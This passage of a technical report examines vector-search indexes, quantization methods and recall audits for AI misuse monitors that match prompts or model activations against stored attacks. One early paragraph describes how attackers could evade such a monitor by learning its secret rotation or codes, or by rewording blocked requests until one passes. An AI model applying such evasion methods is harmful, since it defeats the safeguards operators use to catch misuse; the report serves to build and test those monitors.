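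Loh and Lee tested the guarantee by rebuilding indexes with new rotations. On three pools of 100 million vectors, exact-search mode failed 23 times in 180,000 trials, far below the 1,800 failures allowed by the 1% limit. They also built artificial data on which the failure rate should, in theory, be close to the limit, and measured rates of 0.95% to 0.97%. The test can therefore detect failures, and the rates on real data were much lower because that data is easier.

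The guarantee holds only if queries don't depend on the rotation, and hostile users can violate this condition. Someone who has seen the rotation or the stored codes can construct queries that always fail, so the operator must keep both secret. All queries also share one rotation, so a query that fails once will usually keep failing until the operator replaces the rotation. An attacker who can tell which requests the monitor blocked could try rewordings until one gets through, then reuse it. The 1% bound doesn't cover queries chosen this way.

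### The price of a per-query guarantee

Loh and Lee compared PQR-Search with exhaustive search and HNSW on a 32-core processor. The results are average speed ratios, with ranges for exhaustive search on the largest pools. "Strict" means they tuned HNSW until at most 1% of calibration queries fell below the stated search recall.

| Compared with | One query at a time | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, about 1–10 million vectors | 23 times faster | 26 times faster |
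| Exhaustive search, 100 million | 12–21 times faster | 69–154 times faster |
| HNSW, tuned to an average of 99% | 2.5 times slower | 1.3 times slower |
| HNSW, strict 99% | 1.1 times faster | 1.9 times faster |
| HNSW, strict 90% | 2.7 times slower | 1.4 times slower |
| HNSW, strict 99%, 100 million vectors | 4.8 times slower | 1.6 times slower |
| HNSW, strict 90%, 100 million vectors | 19 times slower | 7.2 times slower |

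The fourth row covers only the 10 of 18 test settings in which HNSW could reach the strict 99% target. PQR-Search did best on queries from a different distribution than the stored vectors. At the same target, it processed these queries 2.9 times faster than the fastest rival when handling them singly and 5.3 times faster in batches.

HNSW remains faster than PQR-Search on large pools with familiar queries, especially when the recall target is low. Its search path grows slowly with the pool, while PQR-Search has to check codes throughout the pool. On nearly 9 million text passages, HNSW answered single queries 15 to 40 times faster, though its average search recall on the test queries was slightly below the 99% it was tuned for.

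At 100 million vectors, PQR-Search took 56 to 71 milliseconds per query on one thread. The running example has 30,000 queries a second, so between 1,680 and 2,130 threads would be busy at any moment:

threads = queries per second × seconds per query = 30,000 × 0.056 to 0.071

That is 53 to 67 processors with 32 cores each, not counting spare capacity. With batched queries, Loh and Lee measured 583 to 1,272 queries a second in exact-search mode, which would reduce the requirement to between 24 and 52 processors. At the strict 99% target, HNSW would need about 350 to 440 threads by the same calculation.

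These figures are too low for the running example, because the vectors in the test had only 96 to 128 numbers. In another experiment, Loh and Lee lengthened the vectors from 128 numbers to between 768 and 1,024, and each query took 1.9 to 3.8 times as long. If the same increase applies to the larger pool, PQR-Search would need 3,200 to 8,100 threads even at those lengths. The running example assumes vectors of 4,096 numbers, which are at least four times as long.

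The comparison with exhaustive search also depends on the hardware. At 40% of its peak, a B300 contributes about 1,100 exact searches of the large pool per second, using all 4,096 numbers in each vector. PQR-Search on the test processor was about as fast, but with vectors a thirtieth to a fortieth as long. Loh and Lee found that exhaustive search on a GPU was faster than PQR-Search for batched queries on pools of a million vectors, and they leave a GPU version of PQR-Search to future work. An operator with GPUs and full batches has little reason to switch to PQR-Search yet.

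The choice is no easier for per-token lookups. The fastest comparable result for a pool near a million vectors is HNSW on 770,000 news articles with vectors of 1,024 numbers, at 68,600 queries a second. At that rate, thirty million lookups a second would take about 440 processors. Exact search needs 273 GPUs for the small pool, with vectors four times as long. The processors might be cheaper to rent, but the operator would have only an average accuracy to rely on, whereas exact search always finds the nearest vectors.

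### Searching within a fixed radius

Misuse matching only has to determine whether any stored attack is within the threshold distance r, not which one is nearest. Database researchers use the term "range query" for a search that returns everything within a fixed distance. Anomaly detection is similar, but it checks whether at least k stored vectors lie within r.

Finding a vector within distance r of a query takes less work than showing that there is none. The search can stop at the first vector within r, but to rule out a match it needs a reason to exclude every vector in the pool. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so misuse matching almost always has to rule out a match. A graph search that finds nothing within r shows only that there was no match on the path it took. Anomaly detection usually takes less work, because most queries are normal and the search can stop once it has found k neighbours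 within r.

PQR-Search can handle range queries directly, using the threshold as the radius r instead of having to find one first. To limit the chance of missing even one vector within r, Loh and Lee divide the allowed failure probability by the number of vectors in the pool. With 100 million vectors and a 1% limit, the chance of missing any given vector within r can be at most one in 10 billion, which requires a margin of about 6.4 standard deviations.

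A misuse alarm can use a much smaller margin. If three stored attacks are within r, finding any one of them is enough. The alarm fails only if the index discards all three, which is no more likely than discarding any particular one. Each vector can therefore have the full 1% chance of being discarded, and the margin falls to 2.33 standard deviations. The operator loses the complete list of matches, which might have helped a reviewer, but keeps the guarantee on the alarm.

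Loh and Lee tested the complete-list version on image copy detection, which closely resembles misuse matching. It missed no copies in 50,000 trials, 1,850 of which had a copy to find. On 10 million images, it was 20 times faster than exhaustive search for single queries and 54 times faster in batches. HNSW, with an average search recall of 97%, missed every copy for 68 of the 826 queries that had one. The larger margin added almost no computation here, because fewer than 0.07% of the images passed the first test. It would probably add more in a pool where harmless prompts lie close to stored attacks, as they did in the codebook tests.

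The index in this design computes an exact distance before it reports a match, so search errors can make it miss a stored attack but can't make it report a false match.

### Lower bounds after October 2026

Until recently, an argument based on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) seemed to give a good reason why no index could be both fast and reliable on all data. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have at most k terms. It holds that, as k grows, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2^n assignments of the n variables.

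The link to vector search is a problem called orthogonal vectors. EPFL's *Fine-Grained and Parameterized Complexity* (2021) explains how to convert k-SAT into this problem. The conversion splits the variables into two halves and writes each half's partial assignments as vectors, with a 1 for every clause the assignment leaves unsatisfied. Two partial assignments, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, which makes the vectors orthogonal. A fast way to find such a pair would solve k-SAT faster than SETH allows.

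Loh and Lee use a conversion of this kind to prove a limit on per-query guarantees. If SETH holds even for randomised algorithms, no index built in polynomial time can both give such a guarantee and answer every query in time N^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. The theorem applies when the vectors' dimension grows faster than the logarithm of N. Earlier work derived similar limits for approximate search with a small distance ratio.

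OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, for a formula with n variables and m clauses:

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which contradicts both SETH and the weaker hypothesis that SETH implies. Loh and Lee's argument that SETH implies slow indexes is still valid, but SETH is false, so their theorem no longer rules anything out. The same applies to older papers that call fast, reliable search impossible "under SETH".

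Some of these limits may still hold. According to the EPFL notes, orthogonal vectors could remain hard even if SETH is false, and a limit derived directly from the assumption that it is hard would survive. The case for that assumption is now weaker, though, because SETH was one of the main reasons to believe it.

The refutation doesn't provide a faster index either. A fast k-SAT algorithm doesn't automatically give a fast vector search, because the conversion runs from vector search to k-SAT. The new algorithm is not practical even for k-SAT. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound uses exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes anything that fits in a computer's memory.

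Loh and Lee also prove limits that don't depend on any such hypothesis. They use a probe model, in which the index knows the query, some candidates and its own public structure for free, but learns about each remaining vector only by reading that vector's record. If there are H such vectors and the search may miss at most m of the k true neighbours, a guarantee with failure probability δ requires on average at least

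(H − m) × (1 − δ^(1/(m+1)))

reads on the hardest inputs. For k = 100, a search recall of 90% and δ = 1%, the index has to read about 34% of the records. For misuse matching with k = 1, it has to read 99%. An index that makes no random choices has to read them all when it may miss nothing.

The model covers partition indexes like PQR-Search. It excludes graphs, trees and LSH, whose search paths depend on the contents of the vectors, so it doesn't prove that every reliable index must be slow. Within the model, the way to speed up search is to read fewer bytes per vector. PQR-Search's first test needs 23 bytes per vector, while exact search on the running example's vectors reads 8,192.

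## Compressing the stored vectors

Quantization stores each vector with fewer bits, so the pool takes up less memory and a search reads fewer bytes. At one bit per number, the large pool in the running example shrinks from 819 GB to 51 GB. The monitor then works with estimated distances, and the errors depend on how the operator quantizes the vectors.

### Scalar quantization

Scalar quantization rounds each number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Gao, Gou and colleagues, in *High-Dimensional Vector Quantization*, give the spacing for B bits:

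step = (highest value − lowest value) / (2^B − 1)

The classical version takes the highest and lowest values from the whole dataset, while a newer variant takes them from each vector separately.

Suppose the stored vector is (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has length 1, and the grid runs from −0.9 to 0.9. With 4 bits, the grid has 16 points that are 0.12 apart.

| Number | Grid position (0–15) | Value after rounding |
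|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 | 0.78 |
| −0.4 | 4 | −0.42 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.18 |

The query (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, −0.1) has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the stored vector, or 0.936 using the rounded values. With 8 bits the step is 0.007, so no number is off by more than 0.0035.

### One bit after a random rotation

PQR-Search's 1-bit codes build on RaBitQ, a method from Gao's group that applies one random rotation to all vectors and then keeps only the sign of each number. The rotation preserves lengths and angles.

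For a calculation by hand, take the rotation that turns (a, b, c, d) into half of (a+b+c+d, a−b+c−d, a+b−c−d, a−b−c+d). The stored vector becomes (0.5, 0.7, −0.1, 0.5), so its code is + + − +. That code represents the vector of length 1 with those signs, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The query becomes (0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.4). The similarity estimate then takes three steps:

1. Multiply the code by the stored vector, number by number, and add up: 0.9. The index does this once, when it stores the vector.
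2. Do the same with the code and the query: 0.7.
3. Divide the second result by the first: 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78.

The true similarity is 0.94, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would miss this match if it relied on the estimate. For another query, (0.7, −0.5, 0.5, 0.1), the estimate is 1.00 and the true value is 0.98. The division makes the estimate correct on average over random rotations.

These errors are large because the vectors have only four numbers. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Practical and Asymptotically Optimal Quantization of High-Dimensional Vectors in Euclidean Space*, state the bound for vectors of d numbers:

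|estimate − true similarity| ≤ √((1 − a²) / a²) × ε / √(d − 1)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−cε²), where c is a constant and the operator chooses ε. The similarity between a vector and its code, a, is close to 0.8 for vectors with many dimensions, which makes the first factor about 0.75. The bound halves when d quadruples.

The error also shrinks as the query approaches the stored vector. If their true similarity is s, the standard deviation of the error is about √(1 − s²) × 0.75 / √(d − 1).

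| Numbers per vector | Size of 1-bit code | Standard deviation at similarity 0 | Standard deviation at similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 bytes | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| 1,024 | 128 bytes | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | 512 bytes | 0.012 | 0.005 |

RaBitQ can also use several bits per number. It tries different scalings of each vector before rounding and keeps the code whose direction is closest to the original vector's. *RaanA* (2025) cites an empirical error limit of 5.75 / (√d × 2^b) for unit-length vectors of d numbers stored at b bits each, so each extra bit halves the limit.

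### Product quantization

Product quantization learns its codes from the stored data. It cuts every vector into chunks and runs k-means on each chunk separately to find 256 typical patterns, or centres. Each chunk of a stored vector then takes one byte, which holds the number of its nearest centre. With chunks of eight numbers, a vector in the running example has 512 chunks and takes 512 bytes, the same as a 1-bit code.

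When a query arrives, the search computes the squared distance from each chunk of the query to all 256 centres and stores the results in tables. It can then estimate the distance to any stored vector by adding 512 table entries. Preparing the tables takes about as much arithmetic as comparing the query with 256 full vectors, which is negligible for a large pool. But the lookups read from scattered memory locations, and they slow down when the tables don't fit in the processor's fastest cache. Scalar and RaBitQ codes allow ordinary integer arithmetic instead of lookups.

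### Memory and hardware

The error limits below come from the formula in *RaanA* and apply to RaBitQ codes. Plain scalar quantization can produce much larger errors at the same size.

| Bits per number | Bytes per vector | Large pool | Large pool plus full vectors | Error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,192 | 819 GB | – | – |
| 8 | 4,096 | 410 GB | 1,229 GB | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 205 GB | 1,024 GB | 0.006 |
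| 1 | 512 | 51 GB | 870 GB | 0.045 |

RaBitQ codes need a few extra bytes per vector for scaling factors. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) describes a version that adds eight bytes per vector, or less than 1 GB for the large pool.

Smaller services benefit most, because the memory needed to hold the pool sets their minimum cost. The full large pool needs four B300s, which cost $176,000 a year. At 8 bits it fits on two for $88,000, and at 4 bits on one for $44,000. A service that searches exhaustively in large batches gains less, because arithmetic is its bottleneck. Its GPU bill falls only if the hardware also calculates faster on the compressed numbers.

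Compression also helps partition indexes, which are limited by memory bandwidth. Searching 128 partitions of the large pool requires reading 31 TB a second at the running example's traffic. 1-bit codes reduce that to about 2 TB a second, a quarter of one B300's memory bandwidth.

The second-to-last column matters because re-ranking needs the full vectors, but these can be kept in the host computers' ordinary memory instead of GPU memory. If the search re-ranks 100 candidates per query, it fetches 0.8 MB each time, or 25 GB a second in total, which ordinary memory could supply.

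An operator can avoid keeping full vectors by using longer codes. Gao and colleagues reached a search recall above 95% without re-ranking when they compressed vectors about 6.4-fold, and above 99% at 4.5-fold. These ratios are relative to 32-bit numbers, so they mean roughly 5 and 7 bits per number. At those sizes, the pool in the running example, which starts from 16 bits per number, would take 256 GB or 364 GB.

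### What re-ranking can and cannot repair

Quantized search estimates distances from compressed vectors, so the distances can be wrong even when it examines the whole pool. An index that skips part of the pool loses neighbours, but it computes correct distances for the vectors it examines. When quantized search underestimates a distance, a distant vector gets onto the candidate list, and re-ranking removes it by computing the exact distance. An overestimate can leave a true neighbour off the list, and re-ranking can't recover it because it only recomputes distances for vectors on the list.

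The remedy is a safety margin, as in PQR-Search. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) describes another search that derives its margin from RaBitQ's error bound. With a misuse threshold of 0.9 and vectors of 4,096 numbers compressed to 1 bit per number, the estimate's standard deviation near the threshold is 0.005. Re-ranking everything with an estimate above 0.885 leaves a margin of three standard deviations, so the search discards a stored attack exactly at the threshold about 0.1% of the time.

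Ranking neighbours is harder than testing a threshold, because the closest vectors often differ in similarity by less than the error from compression. *Fast-TurboQuant* (2026) reports that 1-bit codes without re-ranking found only 71% to 74% of the ten nearest vectors on OpenAI embeddings of 1,536 numbers. Those tests used one fixed scale for all vectors, which is cruder than RaBitQ's correction. Still, an anomaly detector that needs the tenth neighbour should re-rank or use more bits.

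### Queries unlike the stored data

Product quantization places its centres where the stored vectors are, without regard to the queries. Jaiswal, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *OOD-DiskANN*, derive the resulting error for one chunk, where x is the stored value, μ its centre and q the query:

true distance² − estimated distance² = (x + μ − 2q) · (x − μ)

Suppose a chunk has only one number, the stored value is 1.0 and the nearest centre is 1.2.

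| Query | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The stored value is off by 0.2 in every row, but the effect on the distance depends on where the query lies. Training keeps x − μ small on average but doesn't limit the other factor, which is large when queries lie far from the stored data. The errors can cancel across many chunks, but they can also add up if unusual queries all differ from the pool in the same way.

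Jaiswal and colleagues found that estimated distances could be so distorted that a query's true nearest neighbour might not rank in the top ten. Their tests included text queries against stored images, a bigger mismatch between queries and stored items than most monitors face. They reduced the problem by fitting the codes to a sample of real queries about 1% the size of the pool. The large pool would require a million queries, and no one has real queries for an attack that hasn't happened yet. The method is more useful for a known mismatch, such as short questions searched against long stored documents.

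RaBitQ's bound, like PQR-Search's guarantee, covers unusual queries, but errors for those queries can still be larger. RaBitQ usually subtracts a central vector c before encoding, and the error in the squared distance is then 2 × |x − c| × |q − c| times the error in the similarity. This factor grows as the query q gets farther from c. The search can compute |q − c| and widen its margin to match, but it can't make this adjustment with product quantization.

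### Cutting dimensions

An operator can also store fewer numbers per vector. A random projection rotates the vectors and keeps only the first few coordinates. *VQ-bench* (Padaki, Ingber and Liberty, 2026) traces this idea to a result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss. They showed that the number of coordinates needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

Random projection makes poor use of a fixed number of bytes when vectors are long. In the running example, 512 bytes can hold 256 coordinates at 16 bits each or the signs of all 4,096. For vectors at right angles, the error is about 1/√256, or 0.06, with 256 coordinates and 0.012 with signs.

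Principal component analysis instead keeps the directions in which the stored vectors vary most. It often loses less on familiar queries, but it has the same weakness as other codes fitted to the pool. A new kind of attack may differ from normal traffic mainly in a direction the operator deleted because normal traffic hardly varied along it. Anomaly detection then couldn't detect that difference, and re-ranking would help only if the operator kept the original vectors.

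### TurboQuant and the dispute over it

In *TurboQuant*, Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) also start with a random rotation. Each coordinate of a vector of length 1 then follows a known bell-shaped distribution, so they can calculate the best rounding levels in advance, without training data. They prove that the average squared error is at most about 2.7 times the theoretical minimum. Another version uses one of the bits to correct the remaining error, so that similarity estimates are right on average. They report higher search recall than product quantization and almost no indexing time.

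Two groups objected after Google publicised TurboQuant in March 2026. *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* (Gao, Gou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search tests on three datasets and found that RaBitQ had higher search recall at 2 and 4 bits. It also reports that the original speed comparison ran RaBitQ on a single processor core and TurboQuant on an A100 GPU. On the same GPU, RaBitQ encoded vectors 1.2 to 1.8 times faster than TurboQuant, which took up to about a hundred times longer than its paper had claimed.

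Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*, point out that TurboQuant's main version is their own 2022 method, EDEN, with one scaling factor fixed at 1. Fixing the factor reduces accuracy only slightly, raising squared error by at most 2.25% in their test with 128 numbers. The version with the correction bit is much less accurate, and with 3 bits it was less accurate than EDEN with 2.

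Machine Heart's *TurboQuant's Alleged Misconduct* reports that Daliri, TurboQuant's second author, argued in reply that random rotation was standard before RaBitQ and that speed was not TurboQuant's main contribution. He agreed to correct the TurboQuant paper's description of RaBitQ's theoretical guarantee.

Both objecting groups were defending their own methods, so a test by others is useful. Padaki and colleagues, all three from the vector-database company Pinecone, compared 14 methods on five embedding datasets. EDEN and multi-bit RaBitQ were the most consistent. TurboQuant and product quantization did well but did not match them.

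The choice of rotation method may matter little for long vectors. *DASHQuant* (2026) compares TurboQuant with another rotation method. At 2 bits, TurboQuant's lead in finding the nearest vector was 5.4 percentage points with 200 numbers per vector but 0.6 with 3,072. At 5 or 6 bits, the two were tied.

A better reason for a monitor to prefer RaBitQ is its error guarantee. TurboQuant's theorem limits only the variance of the error. With that limit alone, a search needs a margin of about 32 standard deviations to ensure that it wrongly discards a match at most 0.1% of the time. RaBitQ's proof also limits how often large errors occur, which reduces the margin to about three standard deviations.

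### Activations with very large coordinates

Most of these tests use embeddings, but language-model activations often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest, which makes plain scalar quantization coarse. Suppose one coordinate is 100 and the other 4,095 lie between −1 and 1. An 8-bit grid from −1 to 100 has a step of 0.4, so the small coordinates round to only six different values. With 4 bits the step is 6.7, and they all round to the same value.

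Padaki and colleagues list two remedies from work on compressing language models. One stores the largest coordinates separately at higher precision, and the other rotates the vectors before compressing them. A rotation can spread the coordinate of 100 so that it adds or subtracts only about 1.6 in each position. Operators should check that their software includes the rotation, because Elasticsearch's version of RaBitQ leaves out the random rotation, according to Gao and colleagues.

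Rotation doesn't stop the large coordinate from dominating similarity scores. In this example it makes up at least 70% of the squared length, so any two texts that share it score as similar, even in an exact search. If the coordinate is nearly the same for all texts, subtracting the pool's average vector removes most of it.

The closest measurements come from the key-value cache, where a language model keeps vectors for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Gao and colleagues compressed the keys in Llama 3.1 8B, giving an extra bit to the 32 largest of every 128 coordinates, and tested whether the model could still find a fact hidden in a long text. The uncompressed model scored 0.987. At an average of 2.5 bits, the compressed model scored 0.951 with RaBitQ and 0.709 with TurboQuant. At 3.5 bits, it scored 0.977 and 0.962, respectively. These scores measure the model's answers, which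 can stay correct despite errors that would change which stored vector is nearest. An operator therefore has to measure distance errors on activations from the monitored layer.

### A model served at lower precision

Operators also quantize the deployed model to make it cheaper to run. If they computed the pool with the model at 16 bits and later serve it at 8, the same text no longer produces the same activation. Re-ranking doesn't correct this, because it calculates the exact distance between vectors from two slightly different models.

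Compressing the key-value cache can have this effect even if the model's weights stay the same. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques), from the makers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, compares two methods. FP8, an 8-bit number format, changes the attention calculation itself. TurboQuant stores the cache at 3 to 4 bits and converts it back to 16 bits before the calculation. The study found that TurboQuant lowered accuracy on some tasks, and it recommends FP8 as the default. It doesn't measure how far activations move, which could be enough to affect a monitor without making the model's answers worse.

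Suppose lower precision adds a random error of length 0.1 to activations of length 1. A text that is already in the pool then lies 0.1 from its own stored vector. If the alarm threshold is a similarity of 0.9, a query exactly at the threshold moves from a distance of 0.447 from a stored attack to about 0.458 and no longer sets off the alarm. In anomaly detection, harmless queries just inside the threshold move outside it and are flagged.

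The operator can recompute the pool with the model as it now runs, but only if it kept the original texts. Recomputing the large pool would cost about $14,000, based on the earlier estimate of $143 per million texts of 1,000 tokens for a model like Beam. Embeddings from a separate encoder avoid the problem as long as the encoder doesn't change.

### Telling the faults apart

Each of these faults leaves a different trace in tests.

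| Fault | What a test shows |
|---|---|
| Too few bits | Estimated distances scatter around the exact ones, and with RaBitQ each extra bit roughly halves the scatter |
| Candidate list too short | Search recall after re-ranking rises when the list gets longer |
| Codes fitted to the stored data | Search recall is high for held-out vectors from the pool and low for queries from another source |
| Very large coordinates | Many different vectors get nearly identical codes, and the error drops sharply after a rotation |
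| Precision mismatch | A text from the pool, sent through the live model, no longer has distance 0 to its own stored vector |

An ordinary test of search recall can't detect a precision mismatch. It compares the approximate search with an exact search over the same vectors, so recall can be 100% even if every live activation has shifted. After any change to how the model runs, the operator should run a few thousand stored texts through it again and measure how far their activations have moved.

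## Testing search recall on rare and unfamiliar queries

The rare queries a monitor is meant to catch hardly affect an index's average search recall. In published tests, indexes tuned to an average recall of 0.99 fell below that level for up to a fifth of familiar queries and, in the worst case, for nearly all unfamiliar ones. Operators therefore need to test each rare kind of query separately, with samples large enough to reveal an occasional complete failure.

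### Averages and individual queries

Loh and Lee tuned HNSW, IVF and an IVF index with RaBitQ codes in the ordinary way, to an average search recall of 0.99, then counted the test queries that fell below 0.99. At k = 100, the index missed at least two of the 100 nearest vectors for each of these queries.

| Test queries | Tuned on | Share of test queries below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the stored vectors | Similar queries | 5.0–19.2% |
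| Different distribution | Stored vectors | 51.4–99.6% |
| Different distribution | 1,000 real queries | 4.5–18.7% |

The out-of-distribution queries were texts used to search for images and user questions used to search for documents. An operator without a log of such queries has to tune on vectors from the pool, which gave the worst results. Missing two neighbours in 100 may do no harm, but between 8.1% and 95.8% of these queries had recall below 0.9, so they missed more than 10 in 100. On one image collection, with k = 10, IVF's average recall dropped to 0.37, and it found fewer than half of the true neighbours for 60% of queries.

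Tuning on 1,000 real queries solved most of the problem, so Loh and Lee attribute the failures to the mismatch between tuning queries and real ones. But an operator has no real queries to tune on for new kinds of attack. The 4.5–18.7% range excludes HNSW on one image collection and the RaBitQ index on two, where the index couldn't reach an average recall of 0.99 even at its highest setting.

An index with high average recall can also miss every true neighbour for some queries. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, searched 8.8 million web passages with about 6,900 questions, using DiskANN and ScaNN (a partition index with compressed vectors). Both had an average search recall of 0.9 at k = 10. DiskANN found all ten true neighbours for 76.6% of the questions and none for 4.8%, while ScaNN found none for about 0.9%. On a text-to-image collection, again at an average recall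 of 0.9, DiskANN found no true neighbours for 2.1% of queries, compared with less than 0.03% for ScaNN.

Graph searches also tend to return worse results when they fail. Wang and colleagues looked at text-to-image queries for which an index found at most three of the ten nearest vectors. With HNSW, over 41% of the returned vectors were outside the true nearest 100, compared with less than 2% for IVF. So when an IVF search misses the true neighbours, it usually returns vectors nearly as close, while a graph search may return vectors from another region.

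Search failures can be concentrated in one language. In *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search*, Mahdizadeh Shahri, Prammer and colleagues (2026) ran HNSW on vectors for words from Twitter. Average recall was 0.87, above their target of 0.85. When they grouped the vectors by k-means, one group averaged 0.21, while another of similar size averaged 0.99. Over 90% of the words in the first group were Arabic, and over 92% in the second were in Latin script.

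The word vectors came from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, so a modern multilingual encoder may not have this weakness. But average recall could easily hide a similar one. If one query in 1,000 were in a language with a search recall of 0.21, and all others averaged 0.99, the overall average would still be 0.9892.

### Scattered and poorly linked neighbours

IVF and graph indexes arrange stored vectors by how close they are to one another. This works well for a query that resembles a stored vector, because its nearest neighbours are usually close to one another too. An unfamiliar query may have nearest neighbours that are far apart. Suppose the stored vectors lie along a straight line and a query is 10 away from it. A vector 2 to the left of the closest point on the line and another 2 to the right are both 10.2 from the query, barely more than the minimum of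 10. But they are 4 apart, so an index may put them in different partitions.

Jaiswal and colleagues found this pattern when they searched images with text. The ten images nearest to a text query were spread over a larger region than the ten nearest to an image query. Some of them fell into partitions whose centroids were not among the closest to the query, so IVF had to visit more partitions to find them. In a graph, these neighbours had few links to one another, so a search could stop after finding only some of them. At equal search recall, IVF, HNSW and DiskANN took roughly ten times as long for text queries as for image queries.

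Hua, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, examined the graph failures more closely by splitting a search into two phases, travelling to the query's neighbourhood and then exploring it. Most searches complete the first phase, even for out-of-distribution queries, but many then find only some of the neighbours. In one of their examples, the search keeps a list of the five closest vectors and finds the query's nearest neighbour. It would need a list of six to find the second-nearest, because the path there runs through the ninth-nearest, which has already dropped off the list of five.

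Hua and colleagues measured how well a query's neighbours are linked by taking its 100 nearest vectors and counting how many a search could reach from a randomly chosen one without leaving the group. Queries with poorly linked neighbours had much lower search recall. In a sample from a collection of 10 million images, out-of-distribution queries generally had neighbours that were less well linked, but about 30% of these queries had well-linked neighbours. About 10% of in-distribution queries had neighbours with very few links. A query's distance from the pool is therefore only a rough guide to whether the search will fail.

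Longer searches can make up for lost search recall, but they reduce the number of queries an index can handle per second. In *ParlayANN*, Manohar, Dhulipala and colleagues (2023) tested graph indexes on three collections of a billion vectors each. At the same search recall, the indexes handled 12 to 20 times fewer queries per second on the text-to-image collection than on the other two. On that collection, the graph indexes reached a search recall of at least 0.8, while a partition index and a hashing index reached at most 0.2.

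This result is consistent with the finding that partition indexes have fewer complete failures. Wang and colleagues compared indexes that had all reached an average recall of 0.9, most of them on pools of about 10 million vectors, whereas Manohar and colleagues measured the highest recall each index could reach on a billion. A partition index may have fewer complete failures than a graph index with the same average recall, but its operator may not be able to reach that average on a very large pool.

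Because one search setting usually applies to all queries, the extra effort also slows down ordinary traffic.

### Do misuse queries behave this way?

All these tests use images, text-to-image searches, web questions, documents or single words. None uses jailbreaks or other misuse prompts, so operators have to test for themselves whether the results hold for such prompts.

The effect may be smaller for a monitor. Text-to-image search uses one encoder for the stored vectors and another for the queries, which creates a gap between the two groups. A monitor can use the same encoder, or the same layer of the deployed model, for both. Jaiswal and colleagues also found that adapting the graph to sample queries clearly helped on both text-to-image collections but brought almost no benefit for short queries against web advertisements.

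Queries and stored items can be mismatched even when both are text. Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 index implementations in *VIBE* and found that the general-purpose ones performed significantly worse on out-of-distribution queries. One of their datasets matches short questions with longer passages, and its encoder adds an instruction only to the questions. A monitor's operator can avoid this difference in encoding by treating stored texts and live queries the same way, but their lengths would still differ if the pool held short prompts and users sent long documents.

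Jääsaari and colleagues also tested vectors from inside two language models, and general-purpose indexes couldn't reach the highest levels of search recall on them. Of the vectors tested, these are the most similar to a monitor's activations. But they came from the attention mechanism, which uses different learned transformations to compute its queries and the keys they are compared with. Activations from a single layer don't have that built-in mismatch.

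The pool also determines which queries are unfamiliar. In anomaly detection, the pool holds normal traffic, so new attacks and rare harmless uses are out-of-distribution. In misuse matching, nearly all live traffic is out-of-distribution because the pool holds only attacks. A reworded version of a stored attack should be among the more familiar queries, so the most important matches may be the easiest to find. An operator still has to check this, since even some in-distribution queries have poorly linked neighbours.

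### An audit procedure

Most benchmarks set aside a random part of the data as test queries. Ceccarello, Ileana and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Generating Query Workloads for High Dimensional Vector Similarity Search*, show that such queries cover only part of the range of difficulty, and they cite evidence that real queries are considerably harder. Testing a monitor on entries held out from its own pool has the same flaw. A better audit has five steps:

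1. Collect queries in separate groups, such as red-team prompts (attacks written by testers) by type of attack, rare languages, long contexts and ordinary traffic. Keep them apart from the queries used for tuning.
2. Convert them to vectors exactly as the live monitor does, with the same model precision, layer and instructions.
3. Find each query's true neighbours by exact search over the whole pool.
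4. Run the production index at its production settings and compute the search recall for every query.
5. For each group, report the full distribution of search recall and the share of queries for which the index found no true neighbour.

The audit should use the monitor's own value of k. For misuse matching with k = 1, the share of failed queries fully describes the distribution of recall. With k = 10, an average recall of 0.9 for a group could mean that every query misses one neighbour or that one query in ten misses all of them.

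Recording both the distance the index returns and the distance to the true nearest neighbor also helps, because a monitor's task depends on the distance, which may be almost right even when the index returns the wrong vector. *ANN Search* (2026) cites a comparison in which the index with the highest search recall was often not the best at the task it served.

Exact search is practical for an audit, even on the large pool. Twenty groups of 3,000 queries require 60,000 searches. At the rate estimated earlier, that is less than a minute of work for one B300, although four are needed to hold the pool. The operator should then recompute the distances of the closest few hundred vectors at higher precision. Loh and Lee used 64-bit numbers and found that the published answers for two standard datasets were wrong for a few queries. They also count a returned vector as correct if it is exactly as close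 as the true k-th neighbour. Without this rule, duplicates in the pool would produce failures that make no difference to the monitor.

Groups chosen by hand will miss weaknesses that nobody thought of. Clustering the pool, as Mahdizadeh Shahri and colleagues did, and measuring search recall for the queries nearest to each cluster can reveal them. An operator can also sort queries by relative contrast:

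relative contrast = average distance to all stored vectors / distance to the k-th nearest

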